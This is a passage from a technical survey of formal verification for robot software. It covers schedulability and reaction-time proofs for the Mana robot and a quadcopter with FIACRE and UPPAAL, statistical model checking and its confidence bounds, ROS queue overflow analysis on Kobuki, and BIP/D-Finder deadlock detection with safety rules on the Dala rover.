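Foughali and colleagues also found that the task named track, which sends speeds to the motors, becomes schedulable if its period is doubled from 50 to 100 ms. This probably has little effect on normal driving, since the motion component computes a new speed only every 500 ms. The engineer would still have to recheck the reaction times, because they depend on the periods. Foughali and colleagues leave it to the programmer to decide whether the other overruns matter. All the results on overruns and blocking took less than 40 seconds to obtain.

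The periods and WCETs came from the navigation software that Mana used, and the study reports no overruns measured on the robot. The predicted overruns may have been too rare or too harmless for anyone to notice, or they may have been false alarms caused by generous WCETs.

### How quickly Mana reacts

A robot can tolerate some overruns if it still reacts quickly enough. Foughali and colleagues therefore bounded the time for one loop from perception to motion. The loop starts when the wheel component publishes a position. Then the laser component publishes a scan, the map component updates the map, and the motion component publishes a speed. The loop ends at the first position update after the speed is published.

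The "leadsto within" pattern gave an upper bound for each part of the loop, and these bounds add up to 1.274 s. The analysis includes runs in which the robot reaches its goal or finds its path blocked. Building each state space took 10 to 30 seconds.

At 2 m/s, Mana travels about 2.5 m in that time. Foughali and colleagues consider the delay acceptable given the robot's top speed and the range of its laser. The true maximum delay may be lower, because the slowest cases of successive parts need not occur in the same run.

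The bound on stopping is more precise. They changed the client so that it could request a stop at any moment, and proved that the activity sending speeds to the motors always ends within 72 ms. The checker found a counterexample at 71 ms, so 72 ms is the smallest valid limit in whole milliseconds. The proof needed 1,484,091 classes and about 3 minutes.

When the activity ends, it sends a speed of zero to the motor controller. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers at most 2 × 0.072 = 0.144 m between the request and that command. This excludes the braking distance, which is another meter if the robot slows down at 2 m/s², and the distance it covers while the deliberation layer detects a danger and sends the request.

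### Fewer cores than tasks

The results for Mana assume nine processor cores, one for each of the five periodic tasks and four control tasks. Few robots have that many available. With fewer cores, a task may have to wait for a core as well as for data, and the 72 ms bound may no longer hold.

*Formal Verification of Complex Robotic Systems on Resource-Constrained Platforms* (Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues, 2018) removes this assumption for a quadcopter whose flight software ran on a small quad-core computer, the ODROID-C0. Its model of a hovering flight has four components and ten tasks, and most of the periodic tasks run every 1 ms.

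The FIACRE model contains the scheduler as a separate process. When a task's timer ticks, the task joins a queue. As soon as a core is free, the scheduler takes the first task from the queue and runs it on that core until the task finishes its cycle. A task is late if its next tick comes while it is still queued or running.

The researchers compared two ways of ordering the queue. First-come, first-served runs tasks in order of arrival, while shortest-job-first runs the task with the shortest expected execution time first. The researchers used each task's period as a stand-in for this time and gave tasks without a period the highest priority. Both schedulers are possible on the drone's Linux system with real-time priorities, though shortest-job-first also requires a counter that limits how many tasks run at once.

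| Cores | First-come, first-served: classes and time | Late tasks | Shortest-job-first: classes and time | Late tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7,338,151 in 352 s | None | 6,210,003 in 302 s | None |
| 3 | 10,459,826 in 486 s | None | 7,986,495 in 333 s | None |
| 2 | 10,788,413 in 391 s | filter | 7,008,957 in 245 s | None |
| 1 | 40,545 in 0.9 s | All periodic tasks | 32,049 in 0.7 s | All periodic tasks |

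The drone can therefore hover with two cores under shortest-job-first scheduling but needs three under the other scheduler. The task filter, which estimates the drone's position, has to finish every 1 ms. In the counterexamples, it misses this deadline on two cores when it queues behind publish, a task that delivers motion-capture data every 4 ms. Shortest-job-first avoids this by always putting filter ahead of publish in the queue.

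An engineer can use this result to see how much spare capacity the four-core computer has. However, the model contains only the ten tasks, so the proof accounts for time taken by Linux or other programs only as far as the measured WCETs include it.

Using the same model with four cores and first-come, first-served scheduling, Foughali and colleagues also proved that every control task that starts handling a request eventually becomes ready for another. They proved that one task always stores the data it receives from the drone's hardware after 0.27 to 0.32 ms. Adding the observer for this property increased the number of classes by about 8 percent, to 7,923,690. Finding the two limits by trial took about 20 minutes in total.

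Some schedulers are hard to express in FIACRE. One well-known policy depends on how long each task has waited, but a transition's interval in a time Petri net depends only on how long that transition has been enabled. The researchers expected timed automata, which have explicit clocks, to suit such policies better.

### When the state space becomes too large

The hovering model left out the component that plans the drone's flight path. Including it brings the software to five components, eight execution tasks and more than 80 codels. *Formal Verification of Real-Time Autonomous Robots* (Foughali and Zuepke, 2022) reports that model checking with state-of-the-art tools no longer worked on this version, even without a scheduler in the model.

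They turned to schedulability analysis, which calculates a worst case for each task without exploring the combined state space. The drone now had a different quad-core computer, the ODROID-XU3. Five tasks with periods of 1 ms were critical, since a missed deadline could make the drone crash. Each task stayed on one core, and critical tasks could interrupt the others, but only between codels. For a critical task, the longest time from tick to finish is then at most the sum of:

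- its own WCET, including waits for shared data
- the WCETs of the other critical tasks on the same core
- the longest single codel of any less critical task on that core.

In the first arrangement, the task io shared a core with the path planner's task plan. The WCET of io was 0.68 ms and the longest codel of plan took 0.40 ms, so the total of 1.08 ms exceeded the 1 ms period. Swapping plan with publish, whose longest codel took 0.30 ms, reduced the total for io to 0.98 ms. The task filter, which now shared a core with plan, had a worst case of 0.95 ms. All five critical tasks passed.

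A failure in this analysis is less conclusive than a failure in TINA, because the 1.08 ms figure combines several worst cases that might never coincide, and there is no counterexample showing that io can really be late. A pass still guarantees that deadlines are met, provided the assumptions hold.

One of these assumptions concerns locks. GenoM's locks do not ensure that a waiting codel gets its turn, so the wait generally has no limit. Foughali and Zuepke first replaced them with a single queue for all shared data, which makes some codels wait for others that use different data. They then designed a lock that makes a codel wait only for those it conflicts with and lets several codels read the same data at once. With this lock, the longest worst-case time among the critical tasks fell from 0.98 to 0.59 ms.

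For the three less critical tasks, they settled for statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs. With the single queue, all three tasks finished within 7 ms with an estimated probability of at least 99.6 percent, but their periods are only 4 or 5 ms. With the new lock, the tasks finished within 3 or 4 ms with the same probability, which is less time than their periods.

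The calculated times exclude the lock's own running time. Foughali and Zuepke measured this overhead in benchmarks and found it low, and the critical tasks have at least 0.41 ms to spare. But they had not yet built the lock into GenoM or tried it on a flying drone, so their guarantee applies to a proposed version of the software.

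## Exact and statistical checking with UPPAAL

Foughali and Zuepke estimated the response times of the drone's less critical tasks with UPPAAL, which can also check timed models exhaustively. According to UPPAAL's *Changelog*, the main release, 5.0.0, dates from June 2023. UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* also offers a development version, 5.1.0-beta6. UPPAAL 5 combines exhaustive and statistical checking with timed games, which produce controllers, and learning, which improves the controllers' performance. Universities can use the tool for free, but companies and national research agencies need a commercial license.

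### Clock zones

UPPAAL explores a network of timed automata by grouping clock readings into zones. A zone contains all readings that satisfy a set of limits on the differences between clocks. The constant 0 serves as an extra clock, so a limit such as x ≤ 30 becomes x − 0 ≤ 30.

The earlier example task has a 50 ms period and runs two codels in a row, each taking 10 to 30 ms. In its model, t is the time since the last tick and x is the time since the current codel began. UPPAAL computes each new zone from the previous one.

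| Step | Resulting zone (ms) |
|---|---|
| The first codel runs | t = x, 0 ≤ x ≤ 30 |
| The guard x ≥ 10 allows it to end | t = x, 10 ≤ x ≤ 30 |
| It ends, and the edge resets x | x = 0, 10 ≤ t ≤ 30 |
| The second codel runs | 10 ≤ t − x ≤ 30, 0 ≤ x ≤ 30, t ≤ 50 |
| The timer reaches 50 | t = 50, 20 ≤ x ≤ 30 |

The last zone is not empty, so the timer can tick while the second codel is still running, and the task can overrun.

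UPPAAL stores a zone as a difference bound matrix. Each entry gives an upper limit on the row's clock minus the column's clock, and records whether the difference can equal that limit. The matrix for the fourth zone follows.

| | 0 | t | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| **t** | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| **x** | 30 | −10 | 0 |

The −10 in the top row means that 0 − t ≤ −10, so t is at least 10. UPPAAL derives this limit by adding two others, 0 − x ≤ 0 and x − t ≤ −10. It tightens every entry this way with a shortest-path algorithm. It can then compare two zones entry by entry, and it discards a new zone that lies inside one it has already explored with the same locations and variable values.

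To keep the number of zones finite, UPPAAL stops distinguishing a clock's values above the largest constant that matters for that clock.

### Queries about a robot task

UPPAAL's query language covers part of timed computation tree logic (TCTL). Besides E<> and A[], it has A<> p, which means that every run eventually reaches p, and E[] p, which means that p holds throughout at least one run. Users cannot nest these operators, but they can write the leads-to property p --> q, which stands for A[] (p imply A<> q).

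The drone's task main sends speeds to the propellers. As in FIACRE, its manager is in manage while the task executes and otherwise in start. With slightly changed names, three useful queries are:

```
A[] not (main.manage and tick_main)
main.manage --> main.start
sup{Apply.ether}: Apply.y
```

If the first query holds, no tick ever comes while the task is still executing, so the task is schedulable. If the second holds, every cycle that begins also ends, though the query sets no time limit. The third returns the largest value that the clock y can have when the activity Apply reaches its final location, ether. If y starts at zero when the activity begins, this value is the activity's longest possible duration.

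### Message queues on a ROS robot

Without a GenoM specification, engineers have to find the relevant structure in the code themselves. In *Formal Verification of ROS-based Robotic Applications using Timed-Automata* (2017), Halder, Proença and colleagues did this by hand for programs that communicate through ROS. A ROS message waits in its publisher's queue, travels over a channel, and then waits in the subscriber's queue until the subscriber processes it. When a queue is full, a new message replaces the oldest one.

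In a small example, two publishers send messages to one subscriber over a channel that takes 3 to 4 time units per message. Each publisher and the subscriber has a queue that holds five messages. If the publishers send every 7 and 8 units and the subscriber checks its queue every 15, all three queues can overflow. The publishers' queues can overflow because the publishers produce 15 messages in 56 units, but the channel delivers only 14 in that time when each message takes 4 units.

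If both publishers send every 8 units, their own queues cannot overflow. The subscriber's queue still can if the subscriber checks it every 18 units, because six messages can arrive in that time. Checking every 17 units prevents this, because at most five can arrive between checks. Testing could easily miss such a narrow threshold.

Halder and colleagues then modeled Kobuki, a small wheeled robot with sensors that detect bumps, drops in the floor ("cliffs") and wheels losing contact with the ground. A safety controller receives the sensor messages and can order the robot to stop or back away. They used UPPAAL to check whether the controller's three queues could overflow under different settings.

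| Size of each queue | Time between checks | Timeout when no message is waiting | Processing time | Queues that never overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 to 2 | Wheel drop |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 to 2 | None |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | All |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 4 to 5 | None |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 to 2 | Wheel drop |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 to 2 | None |

The wheel-drop queue is probably the safest from overflow because Kobuki has only two wheel sensors, compared with three bumpers and three cliff sensors. An overflow can affect safety. The researchers checked the leads-to property that if the left wheel has dropped when the controller checks its queue, the controller eventually registers the drop. The property fails whenever the queue can overflow, because newer messages may replace the one that reports the drop.

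They also used an E<> query to check whether commands from a program that drives Kobuki around at random can reach the motor. A multiplexer gives the safety controller's commands priority. If the controller publishes often enough and its priority lasts long enough after each message, the query fails, which means the other program's commands never reach the motor. However, the model's safety controller publishes at a fixed rate whatever the sensors report. Blocking other commands is correct while a wheel is off the ground, but would be a fault when the robot is on a clear floor.

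These results depend on settings that can change even if the robot's own code doesn't. For example, the default timeout was 0.1 seconds in one version of ROS and zero in the next. Later work extends the approach to ROS 2. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2* (2024) models message passing with timed automata. In *Verifying ROS-based Applications Using Timed and Stochastic Timed Automata*, Backeman and Seceleanu model whole designs to find their maximum reaction times.

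### Why the drone's navigation software was too large

GenoM's translation to UPPAAL follows the same plan as the FIACRE version. It uses UPPAAL's urgent channels to create the urgent edges that waiting codels need. When two automata can synchronize over an urgent channel, no time may pass until a transition is taken. The template adds an automaton that is always ready to synchronize, so a codel cannot spend more time waiting once its guard holds.

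In FIACRE, the interval [0, 0] achieves the same effect directly. *Toward a Correct-and-Scalable Verification of Concurrent Robotic Systems* (Foughali, 2017) examines such differences by comparing automatically generated models in time Petri nets, timed automata, and timed automata with urgencies. It evaluates how well each formalism expresses the concurrency of robot components and how well the resulting models scale. Foughali separates these criteria because one formalism may make a property easier to express while another makes it easier to verify.

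Exhaustive checking could not handle the quadcopter's navigation software, which adds only the flight-planning component to the hovering software. The task periods may explain why adding one component has this effect. The hovering tasks have periods of 1 and 4 ms, so their ticks repeat the same pattern every 4 ms. The new component's tasks have periods of 5 ms, which stretches the pattern to 20 ms. In that time, the eight execution tasks go through 113 cycles in total.

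The new component also has slow codels. One of them, which plans a trajectory, can take up to 2.487 ms according to the specification published by Foughali and colleagues. It can finish at any moment within that limit, while the fast tasks begin two or three new cycles. Each of those cycles can also end early or late, and UPPAAL has to explore every order in which the codels can finish, because the order affects which one gets the shared data next.

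### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

*Statistical Model Checking of Complex Robotic Systems* (Foughali, Ingrand and Seceleanu, 2019) uses UPPAAL-SMC, the statistical part of the tool, to check the navigation software. UPPAAL-SMC simulates random runs of the model and counts how many satisfy a property. Because it follows one run at a time, it doesn't have to store the whole state space.

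A simulation needs probabilities as well as time limits. David, Larsen and colleagues' *Uppaal SMC Tutorial* describes how the tool gives timed automata a stochastic meaning. If an invariant limits how long an automaton can stay in a location, the tool normally draws the delay uniformly from the permitted interval. Otherwise, it uses an exponential distribution with a rate the engineer chooses. Each automaton draws its own delay, and the one with the shortest moves first. Engineers can also assign probabilities to alternative edges, and Foughali and colleagues took some of these probabilities from experiments with the robot.

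Suppose that k of N independent runs satisfy the property. The estimate is k/N, and the true probability is p. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

P(|k/N − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

To keep this chance below α, N must be at least ln(2/α)/(2ε²). For an error of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, both ε and α are 0.05. The formula gives 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. This number does not depend on the size of the model, although a larger model makes each run slower. Reducing the error to 0.01, the setting that *AS2FM* (2025) uses for ROS 2 systems, raises the number to 18,445 runs.

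In April 2013, the developers of UPPAAL-SMC replaced this kind of bound with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use the exact binomial distribution. Some descriptions of the tool, such as *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019), nevertheless say that it calculates the number of runs from such a bound. In May 2023, the developers also changed probability estimation to a sequential procedure, which determines during the simulation when to stop.

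This can greatly reduce the number of runs. If no run fails, a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval narrows to a total width of 0.1 after only 36 runs. That interval still includes failure rates of almost 10 percent, so engineers should look at the interval and the number of runs as well as the estimate.

### The estimates for the drone

Foughali and Zuepke wanted to show that the drone's three less critical tasks never starve, meaning that no task waits forever for a core or for data. A leads-to query would express this, but UPPAAL-SMC did not support it. They instead added a clock x to each task's manager, reset it whenever the manager changed location, and estimated the probability that x stayed below a limit. For the task plan and a limit of 7 ms, the query is:

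```
Pr[<=b]([] manager_plan.x <= 7)
```

Here b is the length of each simulated run. *Model-based Verification and Validation of an Autonomous Vehicle System* (2018) describes two more kinds of statistical query. One plots variables during simulated runs, and the other estimates the expected maximum or minimum of a variable.

With ε = 0.002 and a confidence of 98 percent, the best possible result was an interval from 99.6 to 100 percent. With the simple queue for shared data, publish and plan reached this interval at a limit of 6 ms, and exec reached it at 7 ms. When the limit was 1 ms lower, the interval for each task was 0 to 0.4 percent.

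The query counts a whole run as a failure if x exceeds the limit even once, so this jump does not mean that nearly every cycle takes longer than the lower limit. If a run had 1,000 cycles and each had an independent 1 percent chance of being too slow, only about 0.004 percent of runs would succeed. The probability therefore depends on b and is not the share of cycles that finish on time.

Each property took up to 25 minutes to check. Foughali and Zuepke write that this time grows exponentially as ε shrinks, but the required number of runs grows more slowly. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs under Hoeffding's bound and roughly doubles it for a Clopper–Pearson interval when no run fails. Statistical checking cannot prove a property with any finite number of runs.

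### Rare failures

Suppose 738 runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate per run is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^738. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0041, so at 95 percent confidence the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what a failure does and how much time a run covers. If each run represents 10 seconds of flight, an hour contains 360 runs. If each run independently has a 0.4 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is 76 percent. This might be tolerable for a task that makes the drone pause on its route, but not for one that keeps it in the air.

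Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million, at the same confidence, takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At one second of computing per run, that is 35 days on a single processor. The runs are independent, so several computers can share the work, and UPPAAL has had a distributed version of its statistical checker since 2011. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion takes about 3 billion runs.

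Foughali and Zuepke give the example of the autonomous vehicle Alice, which was disqualified from the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge because of a software bug that had never appeared in thousands of hours of simulation or more than 450 km of field tests.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs. It makes the rare event more frequent in the simulation, for instance by drawing long delays more often, and then corrects the estimate for this bias. *UPPAAL-SMC* (2012) discusses the technique as a possible extension and notes that the main difficulty is finding a good sampling distribution without examining the entire state space.

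### The effect of the assumed delays

A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of runs, but not for errors in the model's probabilities. The earlier task has a period of 50 ms and a step that takes up to 60 ms. If the simulation draws the step's duration uniformly from 0 to 60 ms, the step exceeds 50 ms in one cycle out of six. If the real step does so once in a million cycles, the estimate is more than 160,000 times too high, and more runs would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

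The simulation can also underestimate the chance that a task runs too long, because it draws each delay independently. For the task with two codels of 10 to 30 ms each, independent uniform delays give a 12.5 percent chance that the total exceeds 50 ms. On the robot, cluttered surroundings might slow both codels together. If their durations were always equal, the chance would be 25 percent, even though the distribution of each codel's duration would be unchanged.

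Measured durations make the distributions more realistic, but only for environments similar to those where engineers took the measurements. Exhaustive checking needs less information because it uses only the limits on each duration and considers every combination of delays within them.

### Exact results for the critical tasks

Foughali and Zuepke needed the worst-case execution time (WCET) of each of the five critical tasks for their schedulability analysis. They used UPPAAL to calculate it exactly from the codels' WCETs, one activity at a time.

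They first bounded the time a codel can wait in the single queue for shared data. On a computer with m cores, at most m − 1 other tasks can be ahead of it, so the wait is no longer than the sum of the m − 1 largest codel WCETs, counting only one codel from each other task. They added this sum to the codel's own WCET. Because the waiting was already included, the activity's automaton no longer had to interact with the rest of the model.

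A sup query then gave the longest path through each activity, from the point where it starts or resumes to the point where it pauses or ends. A task's WCET was the sum of the longest paths of all its activities. Each query involved a single small automaton, so state explosion was not a problem. This sum can be too high, because it assumes that every wait is as long as possible and that all the activities take their longest paths in the same cycle.

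## Deadlock proofs and safety rules with BIP

The drone's full navigation software had too many states for exhaustive model checking. D-Finder, BIP's tool for finding deadlocks, is designed to avoid exploring the combined state space. It analyzes each part of a model separately, then uses the connections between the parts to rule out impossible combinations of their states.

Researchers at Verimag and LAAS tried this on Dala, a rover that acted out a Mars mission. *A Verifiable and Correct-by-Construction Controller for Robot Functional Levels* (Bensalem, de Silva and colleagues, 2011) describes the mission. Dala warms up, drives to a series of locations, takes high-resolution pictures at each and sends them to an orbiter, which one of Dala's software components simulates. On the way it watches for red rocks with a panoramic camera and stops to photograph any it finds.

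### Behavior, interaction and priority

The bottom layer of a BIP model describes behavior using atomic components, which are state machines with locations, variables and named actions. (BIP calls these actions "ports", but they are unrelated to GenoM's data ports.) A transition (s₁, p, g, f, s₂) leads from location s₁ to s₂ through the action p if the guard g holds, and runs the function f on the variables. For example, a simple buffer has the locations empty and full. When it is empty and its variable x is positive, the action "in" computes a new value y from x and moves the buffer to full. The action "out" moves it back to empty.

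The middle layer describes interaction. A connector lists actions of different BIP components that can happen together, and it can have a guard and copy data between the components. In a rendezvous, either all the listed actions happen at once or none does. In a broadcast, one action starts the interaction and the others join if they can. A rendezvous of p₁, p₂ and p₃ allows only one combination of actions, while a broadcast started by p₁ allows four: p₁ alone, p₁ with p₂, p₁ with p₃, or all three.

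Priorities form the top layer and determine which interaction runs first when several are possible. In Dala's model, aborting a service has priority over everything else the service could do, so the service cannot begin another step when an abort is possible.

A translator generates between 20 and 56 BIP components for each of Dala's GenoM components. A message box receives the requests. Each activity has a service controller with two variables, "active", which is true while the activity runs, and "done", which becomes true once the activity has finished successfully. Other BIP components represent timers, locks and data ports.

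### A safety rule as a connector

Dala's requests come from hand-written programs in the deliberation layer, which may contain mistakes. The researchers therefore put safety rules into the functional layer. One rule forbids driving while the high-resolution camera takes a picture, because the picture would be blurred. Two connectors apply it to requests to drive. With simplified names and syntax, they are:

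```
connector AllowMove (wheels.start_move, camera.status)
  provided not (camera.active and camera.model = "Marlin")

connector RejectMove (wheels.reject_move, camera.status)
  provided camera.active and camera.model = "Marlin"
  do wheels.report := CANNOT_ACQ_AND_MOVE
```

The rule applies only to the high-resolution Marlin cameras, so the rover can drive while taking panoramic pictures. If the mission program sends a drive request to the wheel component while a Marlin camera is taking a picture, the guard of AllowMove is false and the message box cannot start the service. The guard of RejectMove is true, so the message box rejects the request and returns an error. The guards are exact opposites, so the model always has one way to handle the request. Two similar connectors apply the rule to picture requests.

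If requests to drive and to take a picture arrived together, each message box might still find the other service inactive and start its own. The model prevents this race with a single token that a message box must hold while it handles a request. Only one service on the whole robot can therefore start at a time, although many can run at once.

The other rules for Dala follow the same pattern:

- The navigation component accepts GoTo, the service that drives to a goal, only after SetParams and SetSpeed have both finished successfully.
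- The camera mount does not move during a high-resolution picture, and no such picture starts while it is moving.
- The rover does not drive while it communicates with the orbiter. A request to communicate aborts a drive that is already under way.
- The battery component rejects a new consumer if the total power would exceed the limit.
- The wheel component aborts a drive if the navigation component has not updated the speed for more than ten ticks of the model's clock.

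In *Incremental Component-Based Construction and Verification of a Robotic System*, an earlier study of the same rover, Basu, Gallien and colleagues added a rule that GoTo can start only after the positioning component has run successfully. They also explored the state space of the navigation component alone and proved that GoTo never starts before SetSpeed has finished. This proof covers only the order of the two services, so SetSpeed could finish successfully and still set a dangerous speed.

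LAAS had previously enforced such rules with a separate program, R2C, which filtered requests on their way to the functional layer. R2C kept its own record of what the robot was doing, which could differ from the actual state of the components. The BIP rules use the state of the services directly, but they protect the robot only while it executes the BIP model. Engineers can write constraints such as "r1 before r2" or "r1 does not overlap r2", and a tool translates them into connectors.

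Connecting BIP components can only restrict what each could do alone, so a safety property that holds for one component still holds in the connected system. Connections can introduce deadlocks, however, because a new restriction may remove the last step available in some state. Bensalem and colleagues therefore concentrated on deadlocks once the rules were in place.

### How D-Finder looks for deadlocks

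D-Finder builds three logical conditions:

- CI, the component invariants, describes the states that each BIP component can reach when considered alone.
- II, the interaction invariants, describes which combinations of locations the connectors permit.
- DIS describes the states in which no interaction is possible.

It then asks a solver whether any state satisfies CI ∧ II ∧ DIS.

A small example from *Compositional Verification for Timed Systems Based on Automatic Invariant Generation* (Ben Rayana, Aștefănoaei and colleagues, 2015) shows how this works. It appears here with different names and, for now, without clocks. A controller can be in start, ready or busy, and a worker can be free or working. The controller moves from start to ready by itself. A rendezvous called "begin" then moves the controller from ready to busy and the worker from free to working, and another called "end" moves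 both back.

Two of the six combinations of locations, ready with working and busy with free, would be deadlocks because one component waits for "begin" while the other waits for "end". Each location is reachable when its BIP component is considered alone, so CI rules out neither combination.

To find the interaction invariants, D-Finder treats the model as a Petri net with one place for each location. It looks for traps, which are sets of places where every transition that removes a token from the set also puts one in. A trap that contains a token at the start can never become empty. The places free and busy form a trap, because "begin" removes a token from free and puts one in busy, while "end" does the opposite. Working, start and ready form another. Both contain a token at the start, so every reachable state satisfies

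(free ∨ busy) ∧ (working ∨ start ∨ ready).

The left-hand bracket excludes states that combine ready with working, and the right-hand bracket excludes those that combine busy with free. No state satisfies all three of D-Finder's conditions, so the model has no deadlock.

This answer is a proof because every reachable state satisfies CI and II. If no state that satisfies them is a deadlock, no reachable state is one either. But some states that satisfy CI and II may be unreachable, so a deadlock the solver finds may be a false alarm.

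Basu and colleagues got such a false alarm on Dala from an earlier BIP analysis, which looked for dependency cycles between connectors. It reported a possible deadlock of the navigation component in which every service was executing while all the corresponding activities were still inactive. The model cannot reach that state, so the deadlock was impossible.

D-Finder can respond to an alarm by computing stronger invariants and rerunning the solver, or by searching for a run that leads to the suspected state. According to Verimag's *Compositional Verification*, a successful search produces an error trace, which proves that the state is reachable. If neither approach works, the alarm remains unresolved, whereas an exhaustive checker always gives an answer if it has enough time and memory.

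In return, D-Finder can handle much larger models. *D-Finder* (Bensalem, Bozga and colleagues, 2009) compares the tool with two established model checkers on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about processes that compete for shared forks. On a computer with 1 GB of memory, SPIN ran out of memory at 17 philosophers and NuSMV at 150, while D-Finder reached 3,000. However, the puzzle repeats two simple parts, and a robot's software is much less regular.

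### Results for Dala

Bensalem and colleagues checked 13 of Dala's GenoM components individually for deadlocks, and then five of them together. The table below gives some of their results, with state counts rounded.

| GenoM component | BIP components | Interactions | States | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna | 20 | 73 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 0:14 |
| Map | 29 | 117 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0:39 |
| Laser | 43 | 202 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1:22 |
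| Navigation | 27 | 117 | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 8:16 |
| Wheels | 56 | 227 | 9.0 × 10²⁹ | 9:39 |
| Terrain model | 34 | 201 | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 13:42 |
| Antenna, map, laser, navigation and wheels together | 171 | 732 | 2.9 × 10⁹⁰ | 5:05 |

Of the 13 components, the antenna took the least time and the terrain model the most. The number of states is a poor predictor of the time, since the navigation component has far fewer states than the laser component but took six times as long.

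The figure of 2.9 × 10⁹⁰ is the product of the five components' state counts, so it includes many combinations that the connectors rule out. Even a tiny fraction of it would be too many states to list. Checking the five components together took less time than checking the navigation component alone because the researchers used an improved version of D-Finder for the group. With the earlier version, groups of two and three components had taken more than 40 minutes.

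The result for the group shows that the five components cannot bring each other to a complete halt. The camera and battery components were not in the group, so this proof does not cover the rules on pictures and power. It also does not rule out one component being stuck forever while another carries on.

### A circular wait between timers

D-Finder found its first interesting deadlock in the navigation component. This component has one timer for its control task, one for its execution task and one that measures the age of its published data. A master timer keeps ticks at least 10 ms apart. In the original design, all four timers had to tick together in a rendezvous, and a timer that had reached its period could not tick again until it had triggered its task.

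The deadlock occurs while the component handles a request for its Stop service. The message box has signalled GoTo to abort, but GoTo has not finished aborting, and SetParams is still running. Each part of the model is waiting for another.

| Part of the model | What it needs before it can continue |
|---|---|
| Message box | GoTo and SetParams must end before it can start Stop |
| GoTo and SetParams | The scheduler must begin a new cycle |
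| Scheduler | The execution timer must reach its period |
| Execution timer | All the timers must tick together |
| Control timer | The message box must be idle before this timer can trigger it and tick again |

The last row leads back to the first, so nothing can move.

The researchers broke the circular wait by turning the rendezvous into a broadcast. The execution and data timers now tick together, and the control timer joins them only if it can. When the execution timer reaches its period, the scheduler begins a new cycle and the two services can end. The message box can then start Stop.

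This repair also makes the deadlock check less informative, because time can now pass even if a message box never becomes idle again, and D-Finder would not report this as a deadlock. Showing that every request eventually gets an answer requires a leads-to property, which D-Finder does not check.

### A safety rule that stops the robot

The other deadlock came from a safety rule. The navigation component uses a map published by the map component to avoid obstacles, and an old map may be missing an obstacle. The researchers therefore put a guard on the connector through which the navigation component reads the map, so that it could read the map only if the map's age was less than 5. One unit of age is five ticks, so the limit is 25 ticks, or at least 250 ms.

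D-Finder found that this rule could stop all the software in the model:

1. The map component finishes its services and stops, so it publishes no new map.
2. The age of the last map reaches 5, and the guard prevents the navigation component from reading it.
3. The navigation component's scheduler has to take part in that read, so it cannot continue.
4. The execution timer reaches its period but cannot trigger the scheduler, so it cannot tick.
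5. Ticks require all the GenoM components to take part, so time stops for the map component as well.

The message box cannot help, because it is waiting for services that need the scheduler in order to end.

As a first repair, the researchers added a connector that let the navigation component read a map of age 5 or more if it aborted GoTo in the same step. D-Finder then found almost the same deadlock. The new connector was a rendezvous, so the interaction could happen only when GoTo was ready to abort. If GoTo was already aborting, it could not start to abort again, and the interaction was impossible.

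The repair that worked used a broadcast instead. The navigation component can always read an old map, and GoTo aborts in the same step if it is running. The repaired rule therefore no longer prevents the component from reading old data, but ends the drive when it does.

Bensalem and colleagues point out that better clocks would not have prevented this deadlock, because an overly strict condition caused it. The rule about pictures avoids the problem by having the message box return an error when it cannot start the drive. The original freshness rule specified only what must not happen. Anyone who adds a safety rule to a robot has to decide what the software should do when the rule applies, and then check for deadlocks again.

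Deadlocked software cannot send the motors a speed of zero, so the robot's wheels may keep turning unless the motor controller has its own timeout. The software also cannot act on a stop request. In the timer deadlock, a stop request was stuck in the message box.

D-Finder also found a simpler fault in the antenna component, where a BIP component took a lock and never released it.

### Real-time BIP and RTD-Finder

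Time in Dala's model was a count of ticks, and the model contained no worst-case execution times, so verification could not show that a task meets its deadlines. In real-time BIP, each atomic component is a timed automaton. *Rigorous design of robot software* lists an engine for such models among the extensions of the work on Dala.

D-Finder's method is too weak for these models because its invariants do not relate the clocks of different BIP components. In the earlier example, suppose the controller has a clock x and the worker has a clock y. The controller waits in start for at least 4 time units and resets x when it moves to ready. It must then perform "begin" when x is exactly 4, but the worker can take part only if y is at least 4. Considered separately, the controller can be in ready with x = 4 and the worker can be free with y = 0. D-Finder's invariants allow this combination, which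 would be a deadlock.

RTD-Finder excludes it by adding history clocks, which record how long ago each action last happened and don't affect the model's behavior. After the first round, analysis of the controller shows that x equals the time since its last "end", and analysis of the worker shows that y equals the time since its own last "end". Both took part in the same "end", so their history clocks are equal and x = y. In the first round, y has been running since the start, while x began at least 4 units later, so y ≥ x + 4. In both cases y is at least 4 when x reaches 4, so "begin" is possible.

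With several workers, the controller's last "end" could have involved any of them, so the equality is weaker. RTD-Finder then also uses the minimum time between two uses of the same controller action, 4 units in this example. The method remains sound but incomplete, so it can raise false alarms.

Ben Rayana and colleagues tested RTD-Finder on a model of a reactor whose controller cools it with a number of rods. With 300 rods, RTD-Finder took just under 6 minutes to prove that the controller always finds a rod ready for use. UPPAAL had no result for 10 rods after five hours, but it did better on a model of a railway crossing and on smaller systems in general. RTD-Finder also took about 15 seconds to prove that a model of a pacemaker never paces the heart's ventricles above a set rate.

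None of these benchmarks is a robot. GenoM can generate real-time BIP models with periods and WCETs, but in 2018 Foughali and colleagues reported that offline checking of these models with RTD-Finder was still under investigation. The tool did not readily support variables or urgent edges, both of which GenoM's models use for codels that wait for shared data.

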